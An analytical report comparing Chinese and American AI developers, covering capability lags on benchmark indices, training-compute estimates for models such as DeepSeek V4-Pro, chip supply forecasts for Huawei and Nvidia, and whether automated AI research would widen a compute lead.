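Epoch AI used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to measure the lag between Chinese and American models for each day from 2023 to December 2025. For each day, it took the best Chinese model's score and found the last date when the leading American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four months to a peak of 14 in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4. American developers built every model that led the index in this period.

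The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is a forecast of how long the follower will need to match today's best model. The backward-looking gap moves in jumps because new models come out only every few weeks or months. If Moonshot were the only Chinese developer, the gap on 19 April 2026 would have been more than eight months, because its Kimi K2.5, from January, scored below GPT-5. The next day Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which beat GPT-5, and the gap would have fallen to five months (own arithmetic from Epoch AI's scores). An average over a year or more is a better guide than the figure for any one day.

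Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so comparing open with closed models is almost the same as comparing Chinese with US models. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones from January to May 2026. Its earlier figure, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

The four-month figure rests on a lenient test of whether an open model has caught up. Epoch AI resampled its benchmark results many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 per cent of the samples. When it required the open model to score higher outright, the lag rose to six months. The average difference in score was eight points, with a 90 per cent interval from seven to 11. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart (own arithmetic).

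Tests of single subjects give similar figures. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at cyber tasks in October 2026, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. On a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, open models were about seven months behind. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. It performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, on narrow cyber tasks and Opus 4.5, released the previous November, on longer simulated attacks. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten in its earlier internal tests.

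The latest figures are from November 2026, when Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, the leading public model, and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese one. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the preceding weeks and added tests on which Chinese models do somewhat worse, so the 18-point gap is not comparable with older ones. The nine-month lag mentioned earlier is the article's forecast, which starts from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, also from late 2026, puts the best Chinese models six and a half months behind across dozens of tests.

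According to other sources, the gap is closing. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper China Daily, reported in October that the difference in performance had fallen to a record low of about 3 per cent. Even a small percentage gap can correspond to a long lag. On the ECI, 3 per cent of GPT-5.5's score is just under five points, and OpenAI took about five months to gain that much at its pace between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 (own arithmetic).

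In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and ask how long open models took to match the first closed model of each. An updated DeepSeek R1 matched OpenAI's o1 after 8.5 months, and Kimi K2.6 matched Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. The researchers conclude that the time to match halves with each era.

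Three eras are few data points, and the result depends on which model is taken as the start of each era. Open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the analysts' own tests. New frontier models also appeared more often in the agent era, every 51 days on average compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era. Followers can therefore match the first model of an era sooner without getting closer to the newest one. Open models matched o1 about two frontier releases later and Opus 4.5 about three releases later (own arithmetic).

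### V4-Pro on both measures

V4-Pro is a good test case because DeepSeek published the inputs needed to calculate its pretraining compute, which comes to 9.7e24 FLOP. That is about a fiftieth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which is a compute lag of 29 months if training compute grows 5x a year.

The lag is longer when measured by release dates. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 37 months before V4-Pro, and Epoch AI estimates that it took 2.1e25 FLOP to train, more than twice as much as V4-Pro. The two lags are consistent, because the 29 months derived from the compute ratio measure the lag behind Grok 4, which was already nine and a half months old when V4-Pro came out. Adding those months gives about 39, close to the 37 since GPT-4 (own arithmetic).

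DeepSeek places V4-Pro much closer to the frontier. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4*, estimates a lag of "approximately 3 to 6 months" based on standard reasoning benchmarks. On these benchmarks, V4-Pro at its highest effort setting beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were four to five months old, and fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were about two months old (own arithmetic). It still trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro on knowledge tests. In DeepSeek's internal tests of agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, it approached Claude Opus 4.5, then five months old.

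CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested V4-Pro in the same month and put it about eight months behind. Eight months earlier, in August 2025, the newest American flagship was GPT-5. CAISI used nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of them were not public, so developers could not have trained on their questions. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek's own estimate is broadly consistent with an American lead of about seven months, and the actual gap may be widening.

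V4-Pro was therefore three to eight months behind in capability and 29 to 37 months behind in compute.

### Why the compute lag overstates the lead

Several corrections reduce the compute lag. The table starts with the gap between V4-Pro and Grok 4 and applies the corrections in turn, using the effective-compute formula with compute growing 5x per year. Each column uses a different assumed rate of algorithmic improvement.

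| Correction | Lag if algorithms improve 3x a year | Lag if they improve 10x a year |
|---|---|---|
| None (compute alone) | 29 months | 29 months |
| Equally good algorithms | 17 months | 12 months |
| Fourfold saving from distillation | 11 months | 8 months |
| V4-Pro's compute doubled for reinforcement learning | 8 months | 6 months |

(All own arithmetic.)

Shared algorithms are the main reason capability lags are shorter than compute lags. Three years after GPT-4, DeepSeek trained a model of roughly the same scale using 2026 methods. It invented some of those methods and learned others from competitors.

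The Institute for Progress estimated the fourfold saving from distillation, and 80,000 Hours and ChinaTalk both describe its estimate. The institute starts from total computing power, where the leading American developers have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones. It calculates that this gap alone should produce a 13-month lead, and that distillation shortens the lead by six and a half months. If compute grows 5x a year, a 16-fold gap equals 21 months. The institute's 13 months implies growth of about 13x a year. This is close to the 15x that comes from multiplying 5x for compute by 3x for algorithms, so the institute's figure appears to include algorithmic progress already (own arithmetic).

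The evidence for the size of the saving is weak. According to ChinaTalk, the institute calibrated its estimate on scarce data such as DeepSeek's experiments with distilling R1. The estimate also fits the observed lag suspiciously well. If compute implies a lag of 13 months and distillation removes six and a half, the remaining six and a half months are exactly the lag that 80,000 Hours reports, which leaves no part of the difference for other causes to explain.

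ChinaTalk proposes other causes too, and groups them with distillation as "drafting", a term taken from cyclists who ride in a leader's slipstream. Leading developers pay high prices for new datasets and the environments in which models practise tasks. Months later, sellers offer the same material more widely and far more cheaply. Followers also hear about techniques that work, and may steal others. On this view, China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not draft so closely behind the United States.

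Uncounted reinforcement learning is the least certain correction in the table. DeepSeek has published no compute figures for the stages after pretraining, so doubling V4-Pro's total is only an illustration. Reinforcement learning is very unlikely to explain the whole difference, because a compute lag of seven months would require the stages after pretraining to have used 19 times as much compute as pretraining itself (own arithmetic).

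An error in the estimate for Grok 4 could not easily explain it either. The compute lag would be seven months only if Grok 4 had used a twentieth of the estimated compute, or about as much as GPT-4 (own arithmetic). That is within the nominal interval for a "Speculative" estimate, but it is hard to believe because xAI had the fastest supercomputer in Pilz and colleagues' dataset and had already trained the first model above 1e26 FLOP.

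The choice of Grok 4 as the leader has a larger effect. GPT-5 scored higher with an estimated 6.6e25 FLOP, only 6.8 times V4-Pro's count. With that ratio, the corrections in the table leave no lag. If GPT-5.5, which came out a day before V4-Pro, used the 1.3e27 FLOP that Nesov considers possible, the corrections leave a lag of nine months to a year (own arithmetic). The bottom row of the table therefore matches the capability lag partly by luck.

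Analysts also risk subtracting the same gain twice. Researchers estimate algorithmic progress largely from test scores, which in later models partly reflect distillation and post-training. Ho's estimate of 10x a year explicitly includes post-training. An analyst who uses it and then corrects separately for distillation and reinforcement learning may make the follower look closer than it is.

V4-Pro also gives a check on the rate of progress. If CAISI is right that it roughly matched the level of August 2025, V4-Pro achieved a similar result to GPT-5 eight and a half months later with 6.8 times less compute. At that rate, the compute needed falls by about 15x a year (own arithmetic). *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives rates of 16x to 26x a year at several score levels where unusually inefficient models did not affect the result. The same calculation with Grok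 4 in place of GPT-5 gives about 145x a year, even if V4-Pro only matched Grok 4 (own arithmetic). Such a high rate suggests that Grok 4 used much more compute than its performance required.

### Why the capability lag understates it

Public benchmarks make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Epoch AI points to evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because open-weight developers work harder at raising public scores. The two assessments of V4-Pro fit this pattern. CAISI used a broader set of tests, including two held-out benchmarks, and estimated a lag two to five months longer than DeepSeek did. Part of that difference may come from the subjects tested rather than from tuning to public benchmarks.

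The measured capability lag depends on which abilities are tested, because compute helps more with some than with others. DeepSeek reports that its smaller model, V4-Flash, performs about as well as V4-Pro on reasoning tests when it can write longer answers, but does worse on knowledge tests. V4-Flash used about a quarter of V4-Pro's pretraining compute, which corresponds to a compute lag of ten months (own arithmetic). Reasoning scores barely reflect that difference, so a follower that uses them to measure its distance from the frontier will look closer than it would on a wider range of tasks.

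Anecdotal evidence from daily work suggests the same. Kimi K3 may score higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on the composite that Cloutier and colleagues built, but staff at their firm still prefer Fable. They attribute this partly to better software around the model and largely to the limits of benchmarks.

Lags measured from release dates also miss the time in which only the developer could use a model. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's Mythos was ready in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the release of Fable. Chinese developers have delays too, so only the difference between the two countries' delays affects the lead. ChinaTalk cites evidence that Chinese companies tend to release their models quickly, and therefore adds two months to the American lead. With that addition, CAISI's estimate for V4-Pro would rise to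 ten months (own arithmetic).

Public data may also understate how long the American lead in compute is, because lists of the largest training runs can't include models that companies keep secret.

These causes add a few months to the capability lag, while shared algorithms and distillation shorten the compute lag by a year and a half or more. Most of the disagreement about V4-Pro therefore comes from interpreting its compute as if DeepSeek had used early-2023 methods.

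### Ranking American developers

Epoch AI's figures show that training compute was a poor guide to how American developers ranked in capability in 2025. Compute might be expected to rank them more reliably because they can all buy the best chips, they hire from one another, and none of them depends on distilling a foreign leader.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
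| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 3.3e25 FLOP | 141.6 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5e26 FLOP | 138.7 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0e26 FLOP | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6e25 FLOP | 150.0 |

In both pairs, the model with less compute scored higher.

Compute can even misrank successive models from one company. OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, as explained at the start of this report, yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. GPT-5's estimated compute is only about three times GPT-4's. If frontier compute had grown 5x a year from GPT-4, it would have reached that amount around November 2023, 20 months before GPT-5 came out (own arithmetic). GPT-5 was still the highest-scoring model in the world at launch.

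The explanation is reasoning training, which suddenly made compute spent after pretraining much more productive. DeepSeek's models show the size of the effect more clearly because their compute is better known. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, V3 scores 133.1 with 3.3e24 FLOP, and the May 2025 version of R1, built on V3, scores 142.2 with 4.0e24 FLOP. R1 used about 20 per cent more compute and scored nine points higher, a difference larger than the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026 (own arithmetic). Some of the gain may come from other improvements made in the months between the two models.

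When a new technique improves capability this much, a developer can get the best result soonest by applying it to a moderately sized model. The developer's newest model then uses less training compute than its predecessor but is more capable. Converting a compute gap into a time lag assumes that compute and capability rise together, so the conversion is least reliable just after a breakthrough. OpenAI's total spending on compute was still rising when GPT-5's training compute fell, so the fall did not mean that OpenAI had cut its research.

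xAI had the largest known training run and gained almost nothing over its rivals. Grok 4 scored 0.7 points higher than OpenAI's o3, a model that had been available for 12 weeks. Epoch AI treats scores that close as equal when it compares countries. GPT-5 overtook Grok 4 after 29 days. Converted at 5x growth, Grok 4's advantage in compute over GPT-5 was 15 months (own arithmetic).

One likely reason is the inefficiency that Epoch AI suspects in Grok 3 and Grok 4, which date from a time when developers were scrambling to work out reasoning methods. In support of this, Grok-3 mini, a smaller version that reasons before it answers, scored 140.7, two points above the full Grok 3. The other likely reason is measurement error. Epoch AI grades its compute estimates for both Grok 4 and GPT-5 "Speculative", and errors of less than threefold in opposite directions would mean the two models used equal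 compute (own arithmetic).

Even perfect compute figures would not be enough to rank close rivals. Given the 41-fold spread in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found, about one time in three, two models from equally good companies would differ in efficiency as much as Grok 4 and GPT-5 do. A model would need about 14 times its rival's compute to have a 90% chance of being better. If the spread among flagship models is only tenfold, the required advantage falls to about fivefold (own arithmetic, assuming efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). That is still a year of compute lag, and the leading American companies are rarely a year apart on any measure.

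In 2026, outsiders could not make the comparison. Epoch AI's May table has no compute estimate for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 or Meta's Muse Spark. Their ECI scores lie between 155.1 and 158.2, each with an uncertainty interval about ten points wide. The scores show that the four companies were close in capability, but are too uncertain to rank them reliably.

### Where compute still explains the lead

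Compute is a better guide to large and lasting differences. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to compute, although the share may be closer to half if their doubtful figures for closed models are wrong. Ho, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, similarly calls compute the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier.

The history of the gap between China and the United States is consistent with this. The compute gap appears to have grown only moderately, and the capability lag has mostly stayed within a few months of its average since Chinese models overtook GPT-4. The effective-compute formula predicts this pattern, since the lag stays the same if the compute ratio, the follower's relative efficiency and the yearly growth rates all do. The size of the lag depends on efficiency as well as compute, but a change in the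 compute gap should still lengthen or shorten it.

The lag is expected to have changed only slightly so far. At the growth rates in Epoch AI's January 2025 study, the gap in training compute would widen by a factor of 1.7 a year. If algorithms improve 3x a year and are equally available to everyone, that would add about two months a year to the lag (own calculation). A single release can move the measured lag by more than that, as Kimi K2.6 would have done for Moonshot, so two years of scores cannot confirm or refute the prediction.

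*Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, discusses why a fivefold American advantage in compute should keep China only three to six months behind. Part of its explanation is that both countries divide their chips among many companies and other uses. The conversion from compute to time also helps explain the short lag. With equal methods, a fivefold compute gap amounts to a lag of only seven months when algorithms improve 3x a year, and five months when they improve 10x a year (own arithmetic).

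Two steady gaps are weak evidence that one causes the other, since American companies have also had more money and paid higher salaries throughout. A sudden change in one country's compute would be a better test, and the American rules of November 2026 may provide one. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to overseas compute. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then not appear until mid-2027. Z.ai has already missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. The article relies on unnamed sources.

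If Moonshot releases a model every six months, its newest one is three months old on average; if it releases one every 12 months, the average is six months. The longer interval alone would add three months to Moonshot's average lag (own arithmetic), enough to turn a lag of six or seven months into the nine or so that Tom's Hardware considers possible. But one of the sources partly blames Z.ai's delay on stronger safeguards against distillation, which American developers introduced at around the same time. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to separate the effect of lost compute from that of lost access to the leaders' models.

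## Total compute and what it says about future leads

A model's training compute shows how its developer chose to use its chips some months before the release, while the developer's total compute stock limits what it can train next. A company that puts only a tenth of its research compute into final runs could train a much larger model without buying more chips, and outsiders who track only released models would have no warning.

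### The share of research compute in final runs

OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research compute in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

Two more companies could be compared from January 2026, when MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) sold shares in Hong Kong and had to publish their compute spending. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of this spending went to final runs. They converted each released model's training compute into chip-hours, using an assumed utilization, and multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. Because developers pay for a model's compute well before its release, they matched each spending period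 with the models released one quarter later.

| Company | Spending period | Research compute | Share in final runs | Cost of final runs (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Zhipu | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The difference between MiniMax and the other two companies may not be real. Much of MiniMax's figure comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 per cent (interval 6.4 to 23.5 per cent). The assumed utilization for pretraining, 15 to 35 per cent, is also low, and at 40 per cent utilization MiniMax's share would be roughly 13 per cent (own calculation). Zhipu's share may be too high, because its filing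 counts rented compute but not the company's own hardware.

These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations, because experiments leave chips idle while researchers fix errors or wait for the next job. If OpenAI's experiments achieved half the utilization of its final runs, those runs would account for about 18 per cent of the computing operations in its research (own arithmetic).

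A gap in final runs can therefore differ from a gap in research compute:

gap in final runs = gap in research compute × (leader's final-run share / follower's final-run share)

OpenAI spent 35 times as much as MiniMax on research compute but only 15 times as much on final runs. It spent 23 times as much as Zhipu on research compute and 18 times as much on final runs (own arithmetic, with slightly different periods for each company). MiniMax looks much closer to OpenAI in its released models than in the resources it has for the next ones. If both companies had put all their research compute into final runs, OpenAI would have spent ten times as much on those runs as it did, and MiniMax only four times as much as it did (own arithmetic). Neither would do that, since developers use experiments to decide which large run is worth starting.

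If followers could skip experiments by copying the leader, final training runs would make up a larger share of their compute. MiniMax fits this prediction but Zhipu does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion.

### Gaps in chips and spending

Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 was more than ten times that of MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's lead over the pair was even larger. But MiniMax and Zhipu are small companies even by Chinese standards. By our calculation, the chips that ByteDance was reportedly installing in Malaysia are worth about seven times what the two together spent on research compute in a year.

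Most of the world's AI chips belong to the hyperscalers, the American companies with the largest data centers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google owned the most. To add up different chips, Epoch converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Its data do not cover every owner.

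Owning chips is different from using them to develop AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's total, but their AI laboratories may use only half of that, since the companies also need chips for cloud customers and for recommending content. Epoch AI concludes that the five AI developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. They could therefore at least double their compute by outbidding other users, even if chip production stopped growing. At 5x annual growth, a doubling equals about five months of growth (own arithmetic). Epoch AI wrote in *Our latest work* in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic might rapidly increase their share over the next few years.

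Estimates of the national gap vary more. Epoch AI puts 72 per cent of recent compute in the United States and 10 per cent in China, a ratio of about seven to one. Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a Beijing conference in January 2026 that American compute might exceed "ours" by "one to two orders of magnitude", according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). "Ours" could mean China's compute or Alibaba's, and he was speaking off the cuff.

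Smuggling can't explain a difference that large. Epoch's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of China's total, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. News outlets attributed a figure of 2 million advanced chips to Epoch, but not every such chip is as fast as an H100. Across Epoch's range, China's total would be between 1.6 and 2.9 million H100-equivalents (own arithmetic), so the highest total is less than twice the lowest.

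Lin's remark about how companies use their chips may matter more than his ratio. He said that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of compute into research on the next generation, while serving customers takes up most of Alibaba's. Suppose Aspen has ten times Birch's compute stock and uses half of it for research, while Birch uses a fifth. Aspen then has 25 times as much research compute as Birch (own arithmetic).

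Spending points to a similar or larger gap. Mint cites an estimate by the bank UBS that China's leading internet companies made about $57 billion in capital investments in 2025, roughly a tenth of what their American peers spent. The AI Futures Project used a smaller gap in its 2025 forecast, citing reports that Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips. It also estimated that export controls made compute about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies. After adjusting for that higher price, a fourfold gap in spending becomes a 6.4-fold gap in compute, and a tenfold gap becomes a 16-fold one (own arithmetic). The lower result is close to Epoch's national ratio, and the higher one matches the Institute for Progress's estimate for leading developers.

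The 60 per cent figure is plausible. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia cost $6.4 billion for 81,000 H100-equivalents. Another Epoch AI summary gives $35 billion for 700,000 H100-equivalents at Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana. Huawei's compute cost 58 per cent more per H100-equivalent (own arithmetic), although two sites are a small sample.

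Epoch AI reported in February 2026 that American hyperscalers' capital spending had quadrupled since GPT-4's release. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, this spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow or draw on reserves to keep expanding at the same pace. Epoch's August study of Anthropic's expansion suggests that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. If financing did become an obstacle, American compute would grow more slowly, and the gap with China would widen more slowly.

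### When growth rates differ

Small differences in growth add up quickly. Suppose Aspen has ten times Birch's compute and increases it 5x a year, while Birch manages 3x. These rates are close to those in Epoch AI's January 2025 study of Chinese and other language models. After t years the gap is

10 × (5/3)^t

which is about 28-fold after two years. On Aspen's trend, Birch's lag rises from 1.4 years to 2.1 (own arithmetic). The lag grows by a fixed amount each year:

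1 − ln(3)/ln(5) ≈ 0.32 years, or just under four months (own derivation)

If the developers' methods are equally good and algorithms improve 3x a year, the lag in effective compute grows more slowly, from 10 months to 15 over the two years. If the growth rates were reversed, the gap would shrink to 3.6-fold in two years and close in four and a half years (own arithmetic).

Final runs can hide this divergence for a while. If Birch triples the share of its research compute that goes into final runs, its largest model can keep pace with Aspen's for just over two years, even as the gap in total research compute almost triples (own arithmetic). Birch would have less compute for experiments, and its methods might fall behind later. An analyst who saw a stable gap in released models would need spending figures to tell whether the follower was keeping up in total research compute or only moving compute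 from experiments to final runs.

The growth of data centers gives an early indication of whether the gap is widening or narrowing. Epoch AI projects that Huawei's Horinger site will grow from 81,000 H100-equivalents to 141,000 by early 2028. If the capacity of the world's largest data center keeps doubling every seven months, Horinger will fall from 7 per cent of that capacity to just under 3 per cent (own arithmetic). But Huawei may build elsewhere, and an unconfirmed second phase could expand the Horinger campus to 50 buildings.

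Older chips do little to preserve a country's share of compute if it falls behind in acquiring new ones. Global AI compute has doubled about every seven months. At that rate, about 70 per cent of the world's stock is always less than a year old. If China held 10 per cent of the stock but received only 4 per cent of new compute, its share would fall to about 6 per cent within a year (own arithmetic). Forecasts of chip supply are therefore a better guide to future leads than today's stock.

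### Forecasts of Chinese chip supply

*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, July 2025) predicted that China would be at a substantial disadvantage in scaling AI for at least the rest of the decade. It said this could change if export controls weakened or if China solved several technical problems in record time.

The main concern was manufacturing. Fewer than half of the chips that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, made on its 7-nanometer process reportedly worked, compared with 90 per cent at Taiwan's TSMC. Software was another obstacle, because developers found Huawei's programming tools unstable and poorly documented. Six months later, Mint reported that DeepSeek had tried Huawei's and other Chinese chips while developing its next flagship model, found the results unacceptable and used Nvidia chips for some of the training.

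Blablová and Rahman cited a reported target of 400,000 Huawei AI chips for 2025, but Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000 that year. They also wrote that Chinese chips were catching up in speed, with the best Western chip only three times as fast. In 2026, however, Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast on paper as Huawei's Ascend 950, and Epoch expects the gap to reach 17.5-fold in 2027. Some of the change comes from the number format, because the earlier comparison used 16-bit arithmetic and the later one used 4-bit.

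Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million chips, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. By these estimates, Huawei's chips will provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's, and at most 6 per cent at the extremes of the uncertainty intervals.

The estimate depends on memory more than on processors. Leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed right beside the processor to feed it data quickly. Epoch's researchers estimated how many chips each source of memory could support:

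| Source of memory | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled for newer chips | 80,000 |

The total matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's plans. By our calculation, less than a sixth of Huawei's 2026 chips will use Chinese HBM. Epoch expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out during the year.

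Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce about 1 per cent as much compute as Nvidia through 2028. Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows. But Nvidia's advantage in compute per unit of memory would rise from almost threefold to ninefold, so its total compute advantage in 2028 would still be about 100-fold. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as China's usable domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

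These figures leave out differences in software, which probably make Huawei's position worse in practice. But they may exaggerate its disadvantage in serving users, because serving often depends more on how quickly a chip reads its memory. At an assumed price of $20,000, Huawei's Ascend 950DT offers as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. A Chinese company could serve customers with Huawei chips and save its Nvidia chips for training.

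Several developments would prove the forecast wrong. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, could expand its HBM output much faster than Epoch assumes. Chinese engineers could build advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuits onto silicon, before 2030. Huawei could also bring forward its plan to stack processor layers in its AI chips, which Epoch expects it to do in 2030, two years after Nvidia. Outsiders could detect any of these changes by buying the chips and taking them apart.

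A change in American policy could have a faster effect. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 computes as fast as an H100, so those chips would provide 3.4 times as much compute as Huawei's 2026 output (own arithmetic). American rules allow H200 sales within limits, but in January Chinese companies were still waiting for Beijing's approval to buy them.

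The council also claims that Huawei could increase its output a hundredfold by 2027 and still not reach half of Nvidia's. That conflicts with Epoch's total, since by our calculation a thirteenfold increase would reach half of Nvidia's 2026 output. The claim roughly fits Epoch's figures only if it refers to chips with Chinese HBM.

The AI Futures Project forecast how many chips each country would have and how it would divide them. It estimated that in 2024 the United States had 75 per cent of advanced AI chips and China 15 per cent, and expected little change through 2027. Epoch's later figures are similar for the United States but lower for China. The AI Futures Project expected Chinese companies to make significant numbers of advanced chips in the early 2030s if American enforcement stayed weak, and in the late 2030s if it became strict.

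In the project's scenario, China begins combining two-thirds of its compute in one national effort in 2026. That effort would have 10 per cent of the world's compute, compared with 15 to 20 per cent for the American leader, a lag of only three to five months at 5x annual growth. If China's chips stayed divided, a company with 1 per cent, the forecast's estimate for DeepSeek, would be 20 months behind one with 15 per cent (own arithmetic). In late 2026, China's leading developers were still training models separately.

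Another weakness of the forecast, raised by a reader, is that its scenario doesn't consider a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips. A war that stopped production there would hurt American supply far more than Chinese supply. In his April 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho forecast more cautiously that the compute gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, and that the outcome after that is much less certain.

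### Whether automated research would widen a lead

So far, a lead in compute has meant larger training runs and more experiments. It could be worth more once AI systems do the research themselves. The argument has five premises:

1. AI systems become able to do most of the work of AI research.
2. The number of automated researchers a developer can run is proportional to the compute it can spare for them.
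3. A developer with more compute has a stronger model, so each of its automated researchers does better work.
4. More and better researchers improve algorithms faster, even if the amount of compute stays the same.
5. The developer keeps these improvements to itself long enough to build its next model with them.

If all five hold, the next model provides even better researchers, and the leader moves further ahead even though the compute ratio stays the same. Ho calls this a wildcard in the competition between the United States and China.

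*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest recent case for rapid automation. Its 22 authors include academic critics of the industry as well as senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, which have a commercial interest in the subject. They cite Anthropic's own count, in which the share of the company's research work done by AI systems under only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent within months in 2026. Extrapolating recent trends, they tentatively expect that by mid-2028 AI systems will complete research projects that take months. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish.

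OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one test, models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run about 20 million automated researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million. This estimate assumes that future systems as good as human experts will need no more compute to run than today's models, and that OpenAI uses none of its compute to serve customers. A follower with a tenth of the compute could run two million. Both numbers are far larger than the few thousand researchers that a leading company employs, so the leader's advantage depends on how much the extra 18 million would add.

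#### Diminishing returns

Chan and colleagues use a standard model from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of a developer's software, and E is the size of its research workforce. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as software improves. Once research is fully automated, better software also means a larger workforce, so E equals k × A, where k depends on compute. Progress then accelerates if r = λ/β is greater than 1 and slows if r is less than 1.

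The best available estimates of r for three fields of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. With the average values of λ (1.40) and β (1.01), progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The evidence is thin, since two of the three 90 per cent intervals include values below 1. The estimates also come from a period when compute was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from larger training runs.

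In this model, λ determines the size of the lead, while r determines only whether progress accelerates. Software improves at a rate proportional to k^λ. Suppose Aspen and Birch start with equally good software and share nothing, and Aspen has ten times the compute. Birch takes 10^λ times as long as Aspen to reach any given level, whatever the value of r (own derivation). If λ is 1.40, Birch takes 25 times as long.

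A λ above 1 is hard to believe, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, even though researchers duplicate one another's work, as Chan and colleagues point out. The AI Futures Project assumes much weaker returns. In its model, a thousandfold increase in research talent speeds up progress only 25-fold, because researchers have to wait for compute to test their ideas. If the same relationship holds at smaller scales, ten times as many researchers work about three times as fast, so Birch would need about three years for what Aspen does in one (own arithmetic). Even strong diminishing returns leave the leader with a large advantage, as long as its discoveries stay secret.

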